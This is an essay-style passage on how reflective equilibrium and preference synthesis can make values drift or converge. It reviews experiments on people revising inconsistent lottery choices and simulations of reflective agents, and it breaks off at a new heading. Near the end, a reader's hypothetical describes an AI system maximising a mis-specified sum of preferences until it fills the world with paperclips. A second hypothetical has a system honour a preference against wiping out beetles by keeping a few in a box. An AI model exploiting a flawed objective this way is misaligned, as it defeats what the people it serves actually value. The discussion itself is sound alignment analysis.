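Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and increases his concern for animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should matter more than animals, so he extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 worries that the boundary of sentience is unclear, so he increases his concern for all living things. Armstrong 5 worries that cases like viruses make the boundary of life unclear too, so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 thinks there may be beauty in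 anything, so he values everything. Armstrong 7 notices that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks, and concludes that he should try to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in an unchanging world.

Every version approves of the next, but Armstrong 1 would be appalled by Armstrong 7. This can happen because each version is compared only with the one before it. Suppose Armstrong 1 gives humans a weight of 100, and each version accepts a successor who gives them up to 10 points less. Armstrong 7 could then give them a weight of 40, although Armstrong 1 would have refused to go below 90.

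Armstrong objects on similar grounds that reflective equilibrium can drift, since its test for stopping doesn't refer to the person's starting values. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, he argues that mistakes along the way also tend to be permanent. Someone trying to balance preserving cultures against individual freedom could make the task much easier by dropping one of these values, and once she no longer held it, she would have no reason to bring it back.

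Readers of Armstrong's story disagreed about where it goes wrong. One pointed out that Armstrong 5 sets out to value everything worthwhile, which is circular, and expected a more intelligent self to notice. That criticism is fair, since the later Armstrongs reason rather badly, but better reasoning wouldn't have stopped Armstrong 3, who has a respectable argument. Yudkowsky said that extrapolated volition shouldn't work like this, then imagined the AI system asking him to identify the first forbidden step and give a general rule against it. Another reader replied that he wasn't clever enough to answer and would need the system to make him cleverer first. Doing that would require a rule for telling which upgrades are safe.

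Someone else thought reflective equilibrium would be less dangerous than extrapolated volition, because it can revise a wish to be altruistic as well as the desires that conflict with it. A person who can adjust both should need to change less overall. The first few changes do seem likely to be smaller, but that doesn't guarantee that the changes will stop.

### Letting the first self judge

Armstrong's remedy is to let his initial values dominate whenever there is a large conflict. He does not accept Armstrong 7's values just because Armstrong 7 is descended from him, since torture could also make him accept almost any values. Now that he knows where the process leads, he would rather change it, even if that means being less altruistic or learning less. He later came to prefer brief hypothetical questions, which also keep people close to their initial values.

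In the numerical example, Armstrong 1 could refuse any version that gives humans a weight below 80, which would stop the process after two full steps. One reader proposed a similar limit of two or three steps, which the person could raise later if the extrapolated self approved. But a person who can keep raising the limit this way is again approving one step at a time.

A fixed limit has a serious drawback: it measures only how far someone has moved, not whether the move was an improvement. Suppose a racist gives people of another race a weight of 0, and careful reflection would lead him in six steps to give them 60. If his first self allows a change of only 20 points, he ends up only slightly less racist. The same limit that keeps Armstrong from coming to value rocks also keeps this man from reaching the view he would hold after careful reflection. Lukas Gloor, commenting on the story, imagined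 an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because the same argument would lead to rights for women, a prediction that would have been correct.

Gloor concluded that Armstrong 1 should have no vote on the outcome until he has gone through all the arguments, because his values may already imply something he finds absurd without his having noticed. This reasoning holds for ordinary mistakes, and a judge who hasn't heard the arguments will block real progress. As a general rule, though, making Armstrong 1 wait would remove the protection, because by the time he has accepted every argument he may have become Armstrong 7 and no longer object to anything.

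A possible compromise is for Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7 to argue with each other. A commenter called Carinthium suggested that a change should count only if Armstrong 1 is eventually convinced, and that neither may use methods the other would regard as brainwashing if he knew all the facts. This is better than letting the first self judge the result on sight. In the previous section, Mara thought it would be wrong to leave her father to a paid carer. She might have been shocked if shown only a future self who had hired one, but she changed her mind once she remembered her own childminder. The proposal would allow that change and would probably stop Armstrong 7, because he would struggle to make a case for killing everyone.

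Another commenter objected that choosing which facts to present means deciding what is morally relevant, which is largely what extrapolation was supposed to find out. Carinthium also accepted that some racists might remain unconvinced. Yudkowsky's distinction between preventing things and bringing them about could help with them, because he requires less agreement among extrapolated selves to rule out a narrow range of futures. The racist's later self could perhaps forbid a particular persecution without overriding the rest of his values, whereas Armstrong 7's plan to end all life would need far more support. But a veto helps only if the later self has better values about persecution, and neither the present self nor the later one can establish this without relying on his own values.

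Armstrong would accept losing some moral progress to prevent his values from drifting, which is reasonable for someone who starts with fairly decent values and doubts there are moral facts to discover. The racist could adopt the same rule for the same reasons, and his neighbours would be worse off.

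## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

Mara, the racist and the seven Armstrongs are invented, so they change their minds as the argument requires. Economists and psychologists have run similar experiments on real people, mostly using lotteries. They have each person make a set of choices that are likely to conflict, point out any conflict, and let the person choose again.

In Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between some lotteries. Savage's choices broke his own theory's *sure-thing principle*, which requires people to ignore anything that will turn out the same whichever option they choose. He thought it over, changed his choices to fit the principle, and concluded, "I have corrected an error" (quoted in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022). Allais thought that choices like Savage's original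 ones were reasonable.

Here is a pair of problems of this kind, with prizes made up for illustration. The person draws one of 100 tickets.

| Ticket | Problem 1, safe | Problem 1, risky | Problem 2, safe | Problem 2, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | €10 | €15 | €10 | €15 |
| 21–25 | €10 | €0 | €10 | €0 |
| 26–100 | €10 | €10 | €0 | €0 |

Someone might well choose the safe option in problem 1 and the risky one in problem 2. But the problems differ only in what tickets 26 to 100 pay, and within each problem those tickets pay the same on both options. Savage's principle therefore requires choosing the safe option in both problems or the risky option in both. Allais defends the mixed choice on the grounds that the safe option in problem 1 guarantees a prize, and a cautious person may value certainty for its own sake.

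### Arguments that move people both ways

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested Savage's axiom on 29 people in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). After choosing between lotteries, people who had broken the axiom read an argument for obeying it, and people who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Few changed their choices, and breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. The result was awkward for Savage, but the sample was small and the lotteries were hypothetical.

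Almost fifty years later, experimenters at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test online with 147 volunteers and real prizes. They told people that there were no right answers and that nobody had to follow the argument.

| Before the argument | Argument they read | Consistent afterwards | Inconsistent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 consistent | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| 60 inconsistent | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

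Of the 60 people who were inconsistent at first, 32 came to follow Savage's principle, and 28 still broke it after reading why they shouldn't. But 33 people who had been consistent became inconsistent, so the number of inconsistent people barely changed, from 60 to 61.

We can't conclude much from the 32 people who became consistent, because about half of the 60 would have done so by luck if they had all chosen again by tossing coins. The direction of the other changes is more informative. Of the 33 people who became inconsistent, 31 moved to the pattern that Allais defends, safe and then risky. Only 2 moved to the reverse pattern, for which nobody seems to have a good argument, and 16 people who had started with the reverse pattern became consistent. People seem to correct a conflict more readily when they can't see a reason for it. If Mara thinks that keeping her job is grasping only when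 the alternative is caring for her father, she has a reason for her cycle, and pointing out the cycle may not persuade her to give it up.

### Choosing the rule before making the choices

People who read an experimenter's argument may not care about the principle behind it. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore asked people which axioms they wanted to follow before showing them any conflict. The 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, earned about $14 on average for an hour.

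For each of six axioms, a person could either have the experimenters use the axiom to make a choice for her or make it herself. If she picked transitivity and chose lottery A over B and B over C, for example, the experimenters would give her A rather than C without asking. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so she was judging the rule in general and not a particular bet. About 85% of people wanted each axiom applied for them.

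They then made 33 choices between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to produce as many violations as possible. Wanting to follow an axiom made no detectable difference to how often people broke it. People who had selected an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not selected it.

Finally, the computer displayed each axiom next to the choices that broke it, and explained how the axiom would have chosen. The person could change her choices, drop the axiom, do both or do nothing, and any of these decisions might determine her payment. There were 468 conflicts:

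| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (choose the same way when asked twice) | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (removing a rejected option changes nothing) | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence (changing a part that two lotteries share changes nothing) | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
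| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance (take the lottery with better chances of a higher prize) | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both or made new choices that still broke the axiom. The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of questions, because stochastic dominance accounts for 194 of the conflicts. With each axiom weighted equally, people changed their choices to fit the axiom about 57% of the time.

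Branch independence is very close to the principle that Savage broke, and the share of people who corrected their choices (55%) is almost the same as in Osnabrück (32 out of 60). The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't invite people to revise choices that already fitted an axiom, so they couldn't observe changes that went against one. In Osnabrück, those changes cancelled out the corrections.

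Transitivity is the axiom that matters most for Mara. When people's choices violated it, they changed their choices to remove the violation in 27 of 41 cases and dropped the axiom in only 2. This is decent evidence that most people who want their preferences to be transitive will treat a cycle as a mistake, though the sample is small.

#### Who kept the conflict on purpose

People left 37% of the conflicts unresolved, but not always because they had decided to. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that some were tired. People left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at their last, a difference that could be chance. In another version, where people had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of using the axiom, the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%, which is unlikely to be chance. Others may not have understood the explanation. The three axioms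 with the most unresolved conflicts all involve mixing lotteries together, which makes violations harder to see.

People dropped the axiom in 13% of cases, which is the clearest sign of a deliberate decision. Some who changed nothing may have been just as deliberate. The economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue that someone can reasonably keep endorsing a general rule while making an exception in a particular case.

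Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, also let people revise both their axioms and their choices, and separate the patterns with a clear interpretation from the rest. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* describes a related design that varies how easily people can see which prizes two lotteries would pay in the same circumstances. If someone then changes her choices to fit the axiom, the researchers count the original choices as mistakes. She might instead keep them to avoid regret, which would be a real preference. This distinction could be useful for Allais's problem, since drawing ticket 23 after turning down a certain €10 would feel worse than drawing it when both options were likely to pay nothing.

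### Conflicting answers about retirement

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. They presented choices in different ways that should have produced the same answers according to the axioms, then showed students where their answers conflicted and let them reconsider.

On average, the reconsidered choices fitted almost all the axioms better than the original ones. The exception involved a counterfactual reference point, a situation used for comparison that the person is not in. The general direction was the same as in the Ohio experiment, although these decisions were more like real life than a $30 lottery.

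Benjamin and colleagues' survey never stated an axiom for students to accept or reject, so students could only change their answers or keep them. This meant they weren't tempted to agree with a rule because it sounded official. But as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, revised answers are harder to interpret when people don't know which rule connects them. Benjamin and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by explaining the conflict, but a student who kept two conflicting answers might still have rejected the axiom or never worked out what it was.

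### Pleasing the experimenter

People who are told that their choices conflict may feel pressure to change them. This pressure was probably greatest in early work such as Kenneth MacCrimmon's in 1968, in which he discussed people's violations of the axioms with them in person. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to measure this pressure by offering people six bad rules, each the opposite of an axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Mara's three answers follow this rule.

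About 11% of people selected each bad rule. When their choices broke one, they changed the choices to fit it in 20% of cases, compared with 47% for the real axioms. Nobody did so for the opposite of transitivity, and in half of the conflicts with it, the person dropped the rule. So some of the 47% may be due to people's willingness to follow any rule on the screen, but this can't explain most of it.

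The evidence for independence, a central axiom of decision theory, is much weaker. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter experiment on it with 500 people online and found 471 conflicts. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of cases, dropped it in 24% and left the conflict in 40%. For its opposite, a deliberately silly rule, the figures were 31%, 22% and 41%. People therefore treated the two rules almost the same way when faced with a conflict, although three times as many had initially selected independence.

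People who did well on a test of careful reasoning weren't more likely to change their choices to fit the independence axiom. Among those with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit and 17% dropped the axiom, compared with 27% and 30% among those with above-average scores. People who changed their choices to fit made their first click after 28 seconds, and those who dropped the axiom after 41. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these correlations have several explanations. One participant said the choices they switched were "the ones that troubled me most", so some people may use an axiom to settle a choice they found difficult. But the results give little support to the idea that careful thought leads people to accept independence.

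Obedience can't fully explain the switching in Osnabrück, because Savage's argument persuaded 53% of those who read it and Allais's only 36%. In another experiment there, reading both arguments rather than only the one against their choice made no difference to whether people switched. This eases the worry about pressure from the experimenter, but a short paragraph was enough to change many people's choices, which raises doubts about how stable those choices are.

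### From lotteries to moral judgements

None of these experiments asked anyone to revise a moral judgement, and it isn't obvious which way that would change the results. People may give up a choice between two lotteries easily because they hardly care about it. Mara would probably be much slower to give up her view of what she owes her father. But she would also have more reason to think hard about a conflict, and she wouldn't be hurrying to finish an hour's session.

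A more important difference is that everyone in the Ohio experiment agreed about what was valuable. They all wanted more money rather than less, so a person who broke stochastic dominance had chosen a worse chance of getting something she wanted. Yet people left nearly half of those conflicts unchanged. Mara's cycle, by contrast, may come from caring about several things at once, so she may not have misjudged anything.

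The experiments also restrict how people can respond to a conflict. A person can change a choice or drop a rule, but can't rewrite the rule or explain that two options which look alike are different to her. In moral thinking, the responses that are ruled out are often the best ones. When Mara's principle about looking after parents clashed with her view of Tom, she rewrote the principle. An experimenter who offered her only the original wording would have recorded that she dropped it or left the conflict in place.

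Little other evidence fills these gaps. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), a later version of the paper by Herweg and colleagues, notes that only a handful of experiments since 2010, when Gilboa called for such work, have tested whether violations are mistakes.

### Consistent but not alike

Becoming consistent need not bring people's preferences closer together, and it can make identical preferences diverge. Suppose a friend of Mara's has the same three plans and gives the same answers. Both see the cycle and want to remove it. Mara gives up her preference for studying abroad over caring for her father, and ends with the ranking F, J, S. Her friend gives up the preference for a job over studying abroad, and ends with S, F, J.

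The Ohio figures show how many people changed their choices to satisfy transitivity, but they don't separate the different rankings that would satisfy it. Two revisions that led to different rankings would both count as successes. Similarly, in Osnabrück, a person counts as consistent whether they take the safe option twice or the risky option twice.

To find out whether reflection makes people more alike, researchers would have to compare how much people differed before and after it. Retirement choices would suit this well. Kimball (2020), in *Dan Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball*, explains that financial advisers usually find out only how cautious a client is compared with other people, whereas economic theory requires a number for how much risk the client would accept. Researchers could measure this number for each person before and after reconsidering, and see whether the numbers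 had moved closer together. Even if they had, people might have made fewer random errors rather than come to share any values.

### What the results mean for each procedure

In Armstrong's terms, wanting one's choices to obey an axiom is a meta-preference. The Ohio experiment supports his decision to give meta-preferences a weight instead of letting them always override other preferences, because people sometimes sided with the axiom and sometimes with their choices. It also suggests that the weight should differ between axioms. Most people would accept losing a preference to remove a cycle, so they might accept a synthesis that ranks Mara's three plans. A utility function that also covers gambles has to satisfy independence, so the method would often overrule people. In 63% of the experiment's conflicts over independence, they either dropped the axiom or left their choices unchanged.

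People do use general principles to correct particular choices, which is encouraging for reflective equilibrium. In the Ohio experiment, people changed their choices to fit an axiom more than three times as often as they rejected the axiom to keep their choices. But they faced only one rule and a few choices at a time, and still left over a third of the conflicts unresolved. Somebody trying to fit all her moral judgements together would have far more to work through, and might tire before reaching equilibrium. The Osnabrück results are a particular problem for the wide version, which asks people to consider arguments for rival principles. If one argument can make a consistent person inconsistent, the views she ends up with may depend on which arguments she happens to come across.

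Theories of idealised preferences require the revised choices to be better informed than the original ones. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that they are, because people had seen both the rule and its consequences. That is reasonable when somebody has overlooked a cycle. It is harder to say which choice is better informed when a person has read only Savage's argument or only Allais's, so a fair test would have to present both arguments. The unresolved cycles also make it unclear what "rational thinking" means in these theories. If it rules out cycles by definition, as Greaves and Lederman seem to expect, the people who kept theirs were not yet thinking rationally. If it means thinking carefully with the facts in view, some of them might keep their cycles however long they thought.

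## Whether convergence from different starting points loses what should be kept

Mara and her friend gave the same three answers and ended up with different rankings. Armstrong's objection of 2019 concerns the opposite case, in which people who begin far apart end up alike. In the Future of Life Institute interview he argues against reflective equilibrium, in his sense of agreement between a person's preferences and meta-preferences, roughly as follows:

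1. People with very simple preferences reach equilibrium easily, and so do people with flat ones, who are indifferent between everything. Aiming for equilibrium therefore pushes people towards simplicity.
2. The human brain is a jumble, and there is no reason to expect its preferences to have a simple equilibrium.
3. If people with very different preferences end up with similar ones, the procedure has thrown away many details of what they wanted.
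4. Losing valuable preferences is a much bigger risk than any gain in simplicity or elegance could justify.

He concludes that a messier procedure is better if it keeps more of what people started with. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because if different starting points lead to the same place, nobody can work out from the result where people began. But it doesn't follow that the lost details were worth keeping.

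### Counting what a procedure throws away

We can measure the loss in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose many people compare Mara's three plans two at a time: caring for her father (F), keeping her job (J) and studying abroad (S). Each person gives three answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. If all eight are equally likely, a person's pattern contains 3 bits. Six patterns are consistent rankings and two are cycles.

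| What the rule does | Different results | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves every pattern alone | 8 | 3 |
| Keeps the six rankings and turns the two cycles into two different rankings | 6 | 2.5 |
| Gives everyone the same ranking | 1 | 0 |

We get the 2.5 by working out how much more we would need to know to recover the original answers. Four of the six rankings can each come from only one pattern of answers. The other two can each come from either a ranking or a cycle, so we would need one more yes-or-no answer to tell which. Half of the people get one of those two rankings, so the average loss is half a bit. No rule that gives everyone a strict ranking can lose less in this example, because eight patterns have to fit into six rankings. Armstrong's complaint therefore has to be about losing more than half a bit.

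The count doesn't measure whether the rule treats people well. A rule that reversed all six consistent rankings could also leave 2.5 bits, because reversing them again would recover the originals. But it would give the people who held those rankings the opposite of what they wanted.

We also can't learn from the count which bits mattered. Suppose an interviewer tosses a coin to decide whether to mention J or S first, and Mara always prefers whichever she hears first. Her answer contains one bit, but it is a fact about the coin. Her firm preference between F and J contains another. A rule that keeps only the firm preference and a rule that keeps only the effect of the coin each keep one of the two bits, but only the first improves the record of what Mara wants. If that rule brings her into agreement with somebody who heard the plans in the other order, the convergence is a gain.

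People can even converge without giving anything up. Suppose Mara starts with the judgement that a neighbour in need must get help, and her friend starts with the judgement that a good carer would do as well as a daughter. Each later accepts both judgements and a principle that explains them. We can no longer tell from their final views who started with which judgement, so information is lost, but both still believe everything they believed at the start.

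It is difficult to drop the effects of coins while keeping the convictions. Statisticians have a similar problem when they fit a curve to scattered measurements. They use a *regulariser*, a penalty that favours simpler curves. If it is too strong, the curve misses real bends, and if it is too weak, the curve follows random errors. Statisticians can tune the penalty by checking the curve against new measurements. Armstrong points out that nobody can do this with values, because there is no known right answer, and he recommends a very weak regulariser. But without a right answer, nobody can check that a weak regulariser is correct either. His case therefore depends on the fourth premise, that oversimplifying could lose most of what people value, whereas keeping too much would only be a little inefficient.

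### When agreement is evidence

Moral realists can welcome the third premise. Suppose ten pupils add up the same long column of figures and get ten different totals. They check their work, and now all ten get 4,372. Nobody could work out their first answers from this total, but checking removed only their mistakes.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter read the philosopher Michael Smith as holding that moral realism can be true only if rational inquirers would converge on a common moral view. Such convergence may not be enough to make realism true. But if there are moral facts and careful thinking helps people find them, we would expect careful thinkers to agree more as they continue. In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath considered the related requirement that a good method "should lead rational inquirers who impeccably follow that method to converge".

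Agreement is stronger evidence for a claim the less likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a careful person accepts a moral claim with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. If five such people consider the claim independently and all accept it, their agreement is (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69, times as likely if the claim is true. If four of them copied the fifth, it is only about 2.3 times as likely. If all five followed a procedure that leads everybody to accept the claim, they would have agreed either way, so their agreement is no evidence for it.

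In practice, agreement often has a mixture of causes. Baumgaertner and Lassiter mention judges, who have to follow earlier rulings, and philosophy teachers, who may tell students which verdict on a thought experiment is the most popular. They also suggest that people may converge because they happened to make similar choices while reflecting, whatever the subject. Researchers can test for this by changing the procedure, for example by giving people the same cases in a different order. If people still agree, the order probably wasn't the cause, but if they no longer agree, their earlier agreement wasn't good evidence.

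Armstrong himself relies on agreement between very different people, but for a narrower purpose. An AI system designed to have little impact on the world must classify a nuclear war as a large impact and switching on an orange light as a small one. He says that Hitler, Gandhi and the film villain Thanos would all understand this difference, so a designer doesn't need to know what each of them wants. The three agree before anyone applies a procedure, so nothing can be lost through convergence.

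The realist reply works better for moral judgements than for preferences. If Mara and her friend both conclude that hiring a carer is permissible, each has some reason to trust the other's conclusion, but if they both come to prefer studying abroad, they haven't discovered a fact about where everyone should live. Armstrong doubts that there are moral facts, so he has little reason to see details lost through convergence as corrected mistakes. A realist would say that he has assumed the answer to the main question.

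### Whether people reach the same equilibrium

Armstrong and the realist disagree about what convergence would mean, but reflective equilibrium may not make people converge. Kelly and McGrath accepted for the sake of argument that one person with one starting point always reaches the same equilibrium. They denied that people with different starting points always reach the same one, because their initial differences may survive reflection.

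#### Ten agents and their principles

Baumgaertner and Lassiter tested this with a simulation of ten agents. A case in their model is a list of yes-or-no features, such as YYNY. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance. For instance, a principle with the central case YYYY and a tolerance of 0.25 covers YYYY and the four cases that differ from it in one feature. The agent has intuitions about whether to accept or reject some cases. It considers the cases one at a time, and if an intuition conflicts with its principle, it can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose rules that guarantee that each agent reaches its own equilibrium.

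When the agents had little in common at the start, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Even when they all began with the same principle, they tended to move apart, and more so when they had more intuitions, because each intuition can cause a conflict that requires a choice. They agreed fairly reliably only if they also used the same strategy for resolving conflicts, ranked the features in the same order of importance, had the same number of intuitions, and met the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried grouping the intuitions around one key feature, as if there were something definite to find. This helped only when few cases came with an intuition, and made no noticeable difference once about a tenth of the cases did.

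Kelly and McGrath blamed different starting points for the lack of convergence. These results suggest that choices made along the way are enough to cause it.

The agents that usually adjusted their tolerance agreed most often. Their agreement is less impressive because an agent that changes only its tolerance can reach very few final views. It can also narrow its principle until no case satisfies it, not even the central one. An agent that rejects every case has a perfectly stable view, much like someone with flat preferences. So the strategy that produced the most agreement could also produce the kind of empty equilibrium that Armstrong worries about.

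#### Agreement with nothing to be right about

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) found more agreement using the model from *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points. The overall score gave a weight of 0.55 to account (how well the theory fits the commitments), 0.35 to systematicity (how much follows from how few principles) and 0.10 to faithfulness to the starting point. He counted only full equilibria, in which this score is as high as possible and the theory implies all of the final commitments and nothing else.

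| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 | 52% |
| Of these, starting points that led to only one | 10,440 of 13,621 | 77% |
| Pairs that reached the same equilibrium, where each starting point led to only one | 648 of 2,444 | 27% |

Reflection also made different views easier to combine. The share of pairs that were compatible, meaning that one person could hold both views without contradiction, rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it. Part of this rise comes from individual views becoming consistent, because a view that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other view. The figures also exclude the nearly half of starting points that never led to a full equilibrium.

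The sentences in Freivogel's simulation are placeholders with no content, linked by random arguments, so the simulated people can be right or wrong only about logic. Even so, over a quarter of the pairs reached exactly the same view. This agreement comes entirely from the shared arguments and the procedure, so it can't be a sign of moral truth. Anyone who treats agreement among real people as evidence should first ask how much of it the procedure would have produced anyway.

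Freivogel thinks that systematicity explains much of the agreement, since it limits which theories people find attractive. To see how many end points there were, he ran the model from every possible starting point on 30 sets of arguments. He also repeated both experiments with different weights:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs reaching the same equilibrium | Typical number of end points |
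|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 16 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 22 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 33 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 55 |

In the top three rows, faithfulness stays at 0.10 while systematicity rises from 0.20 to 0.55, and the number of end points halves from 32 to 16. At least in this model, this is good support for Armstrong's first premise, that the more a procedure rewards simple theories, the fewer places people can end up. The share of pairs that agree doesn't rise as steadily, so rewarding simplicity isn't the only influence on agreement.

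In one of the 30 sets, 1,143 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and there were 22 different end points. If the starting points were equally likely, each contained about 10.2 bits of information, of which at most 4.5 could survive, so by this rough estimate more than half was lost. Some of the lost information described contradictions or which sentences a person had no view on, so we can't treat all of it as lost convictions.

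#### Two complaints at once

If reflective equilibrium didn't make people converge, Armstrong's objection wouldn't apply, because people would keep their differences. But critics who call the method arbitrary would have a stronger case, since a person's final view would depend on accidents such as where she began or which case she considered first. Others complain that reflection changes too little, which Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* describes as a long-standing objection.

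The simulations suggest that both complaints can be true at once, because the method can lose details and still be arbitrary. Reducing 1,143 starting points to 22 end points loses a great deal. Yet in the experiment with pairs, 23% of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium could lead to more than one, depending on how the computer randomly broke ties. Someone who started from one of these points could give up many of her original judgements and still reach a view that depended on a random tie-break.

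A person's initial beliefs limit what she can end up believing through reflective equilibrium, although critics sometimes claim that the method can justify anything. From one starting point, the different equilibria covered every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 cases. This limit is reassuring only if she began with decent beliefs. Across starting points, in all 30 sets of arguments, every sentence belonged to some equilibrium and so did its negation, so no single opinion was ruled out for everyone.

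A real person may not reach even one equilibrium. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* warns against hoping for universal moral agreement, and imagines someone thinking about the trolley cases. She distrusts her reluctance to push the man because it may be a leftover from evolution. Then she notices that her wish to save the greater number may have the same origin. She next favours saving the greater number because brain studies link that choice to reasoning rather than emotion, and then wonders why reasoning should be the better guide. Each step is sensible, but she could easily go on indefinitely. The simulations avoid this problem because their rules make the agents stop.

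There are two other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to people. First, the simulated agents never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who did would converge much faster. Some of that extra agreement would come from good arguments and some from influence. Second, both models concern judgements and principles rather than preferences and meta-preferences, so nobody has yet tested how far Armstrong's version of equilibrium makes people converge.

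### Synthesis loses details too

Armstrong's method also turns many different inputs into the same output. Suppose another person prefers F to J by 3 points, S to J by 1 and F to S by 2. Her answers are consistent, and ordinary least squares gives her scores of 5/3 for F, −1/3 for S and −4/3 for J. Mara gets the same scores because the rule discards the cyclic remainder of her answers. The two utility functions therefore don't show which woman was torn between her plans.

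The weighted sum similarly obscures the reasons for a preference. Mara's total of 0.64 for caring for her father comes mostly from duty. Someone who cared only about money could give the same plan 0.64 because she expected an inheritance. If their other totals also matched, the two would have identical utility functions over these plans, but they would react differently if the father changed his will.

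So Armstrong can't object to information loss as such, but he can say that synthesis loses less and favours simplicity only if the person wants it to. His best illustration is a person who has hardly thought about *population ethics*, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people.

#### A person who dislikes the conclusion

This person has a vague preference for total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the largest sum of well-being. She also cares about equality, remembers many examples of good and bad lives from history, books and films, and has a meta-preference for simple theories.

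She then hears an argument that starts with 100 people who each have a well-being of 10. The first change adds another 100 people with a well-being of 2, whose lives are worth living and whose arrival harms nobody. The second makes everyone equal and raises the average from 6 to 7. Each change seems to be an improvement. But repeating changes like these leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and the argument implies that this population is better than the original 100 happy people. Philosophers call that implication the *repugnant conclusion*.

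*Integral vs differential ethics, continued* distinguishes differential reasoning, in which a person accepts a conclusion because she accepts every step towards it, from integral reasoning, in which she considers the end point as a whole. The conflict between the two resembles the problem of drift by approved steps, except that here the person can see the end point before she starts.

The person in Armstrong's example finds the steps logical but the end point awful. If she wanted only a simple and consistent view, she could adopt total utilitarianism and give up everything that conflicts with it. Synthesis keeps all three of her preferences. Her wish for simplicity, combined with the argument, gives total utilitarianism some extra weight, but Armstrong limits it because the argument doesn't work on egalitarian assumptions. He summarises her examples as mainly a form of *prioritarianism*,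 which Holtug roughly defines as the view that it is better to benefit a person the worse off she is.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the final weights are 0.4 for total well-being, 0.2 for equality and 0.4 for her examples, and each future gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of the three.

| Future | Total well-being | Equality | Her examples | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enormous population, lives barely worth living | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
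| Large, happy and fairly equal population | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Small, very happy and equal population | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |

The enormous population would rank highest under total utilitarianism alone, but the weighted sum ranks the large and happy one first because it does well on all three counts. Armstrong describes the result of his own example similarly, as allowing a little more inequality in return for a large gain in total well-being, and mainly ruling out futures that do extremely well in one respect and terribly in the others.

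Only her examples count against the enormous population, because everyone in it is equally badly off and so there is no inequality. If total well-being keeps twice the weight of equality, her examples need more than a quarter of the total weight to change the choice. With a weight of 0.1, they would still be part of her utility function, but she would get the future she finds repugnant.

#### What keeping everything costs

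Armstrong argues that a weak preference makes little difference to most decisions, so keeping it does little harm. He also says that most imagined AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple. A reader replied that a complicated function can be just as dangerous. Suppose it adds up 1,000 weak preferences, each meant to contribute very little, but a mistake in one definition lets that preference contribute 1,000,000 in a world full of paperclips. An AI system maximising the sum would make paperclips. Each extra preference is another chance to make such a mistake, so keeping them all is riskier than Armstrong suggests.

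The reader also imagined a slight preference against wiping out all the beetles. A system could satisfy it by keeping a few beetles in a box and using almost everything else for something worthless. The preference would survive the procedure but protect little of what the person cared about. Armstrong agreed that a smooth minimum would be better than a sum, and said that not throwing preferences away is necessary but not sufficient. In the table above, a plain minimum would choose the large and happy population whatever the weights were. But a minimum also gives a trivial preference great influence, since one very low score can rule out an otherwise excellent future.

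Turning examples into a general theory can also add preferences that the person never had, even if it appears to preserve their original intuition. Holtug notes that when the number of people can change, prioritarianism surprisingly seems to imply that creating a new person with a well-being of 5 is better than raising an existing person from 5 to 10. He still thinks prioritarianism is more plausible overall than total utilitarianism. But someone moved by a novel about poverty probably had no opinion about creating people, and may not want one.

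### Three ways to lose less

#### Staying close to the start

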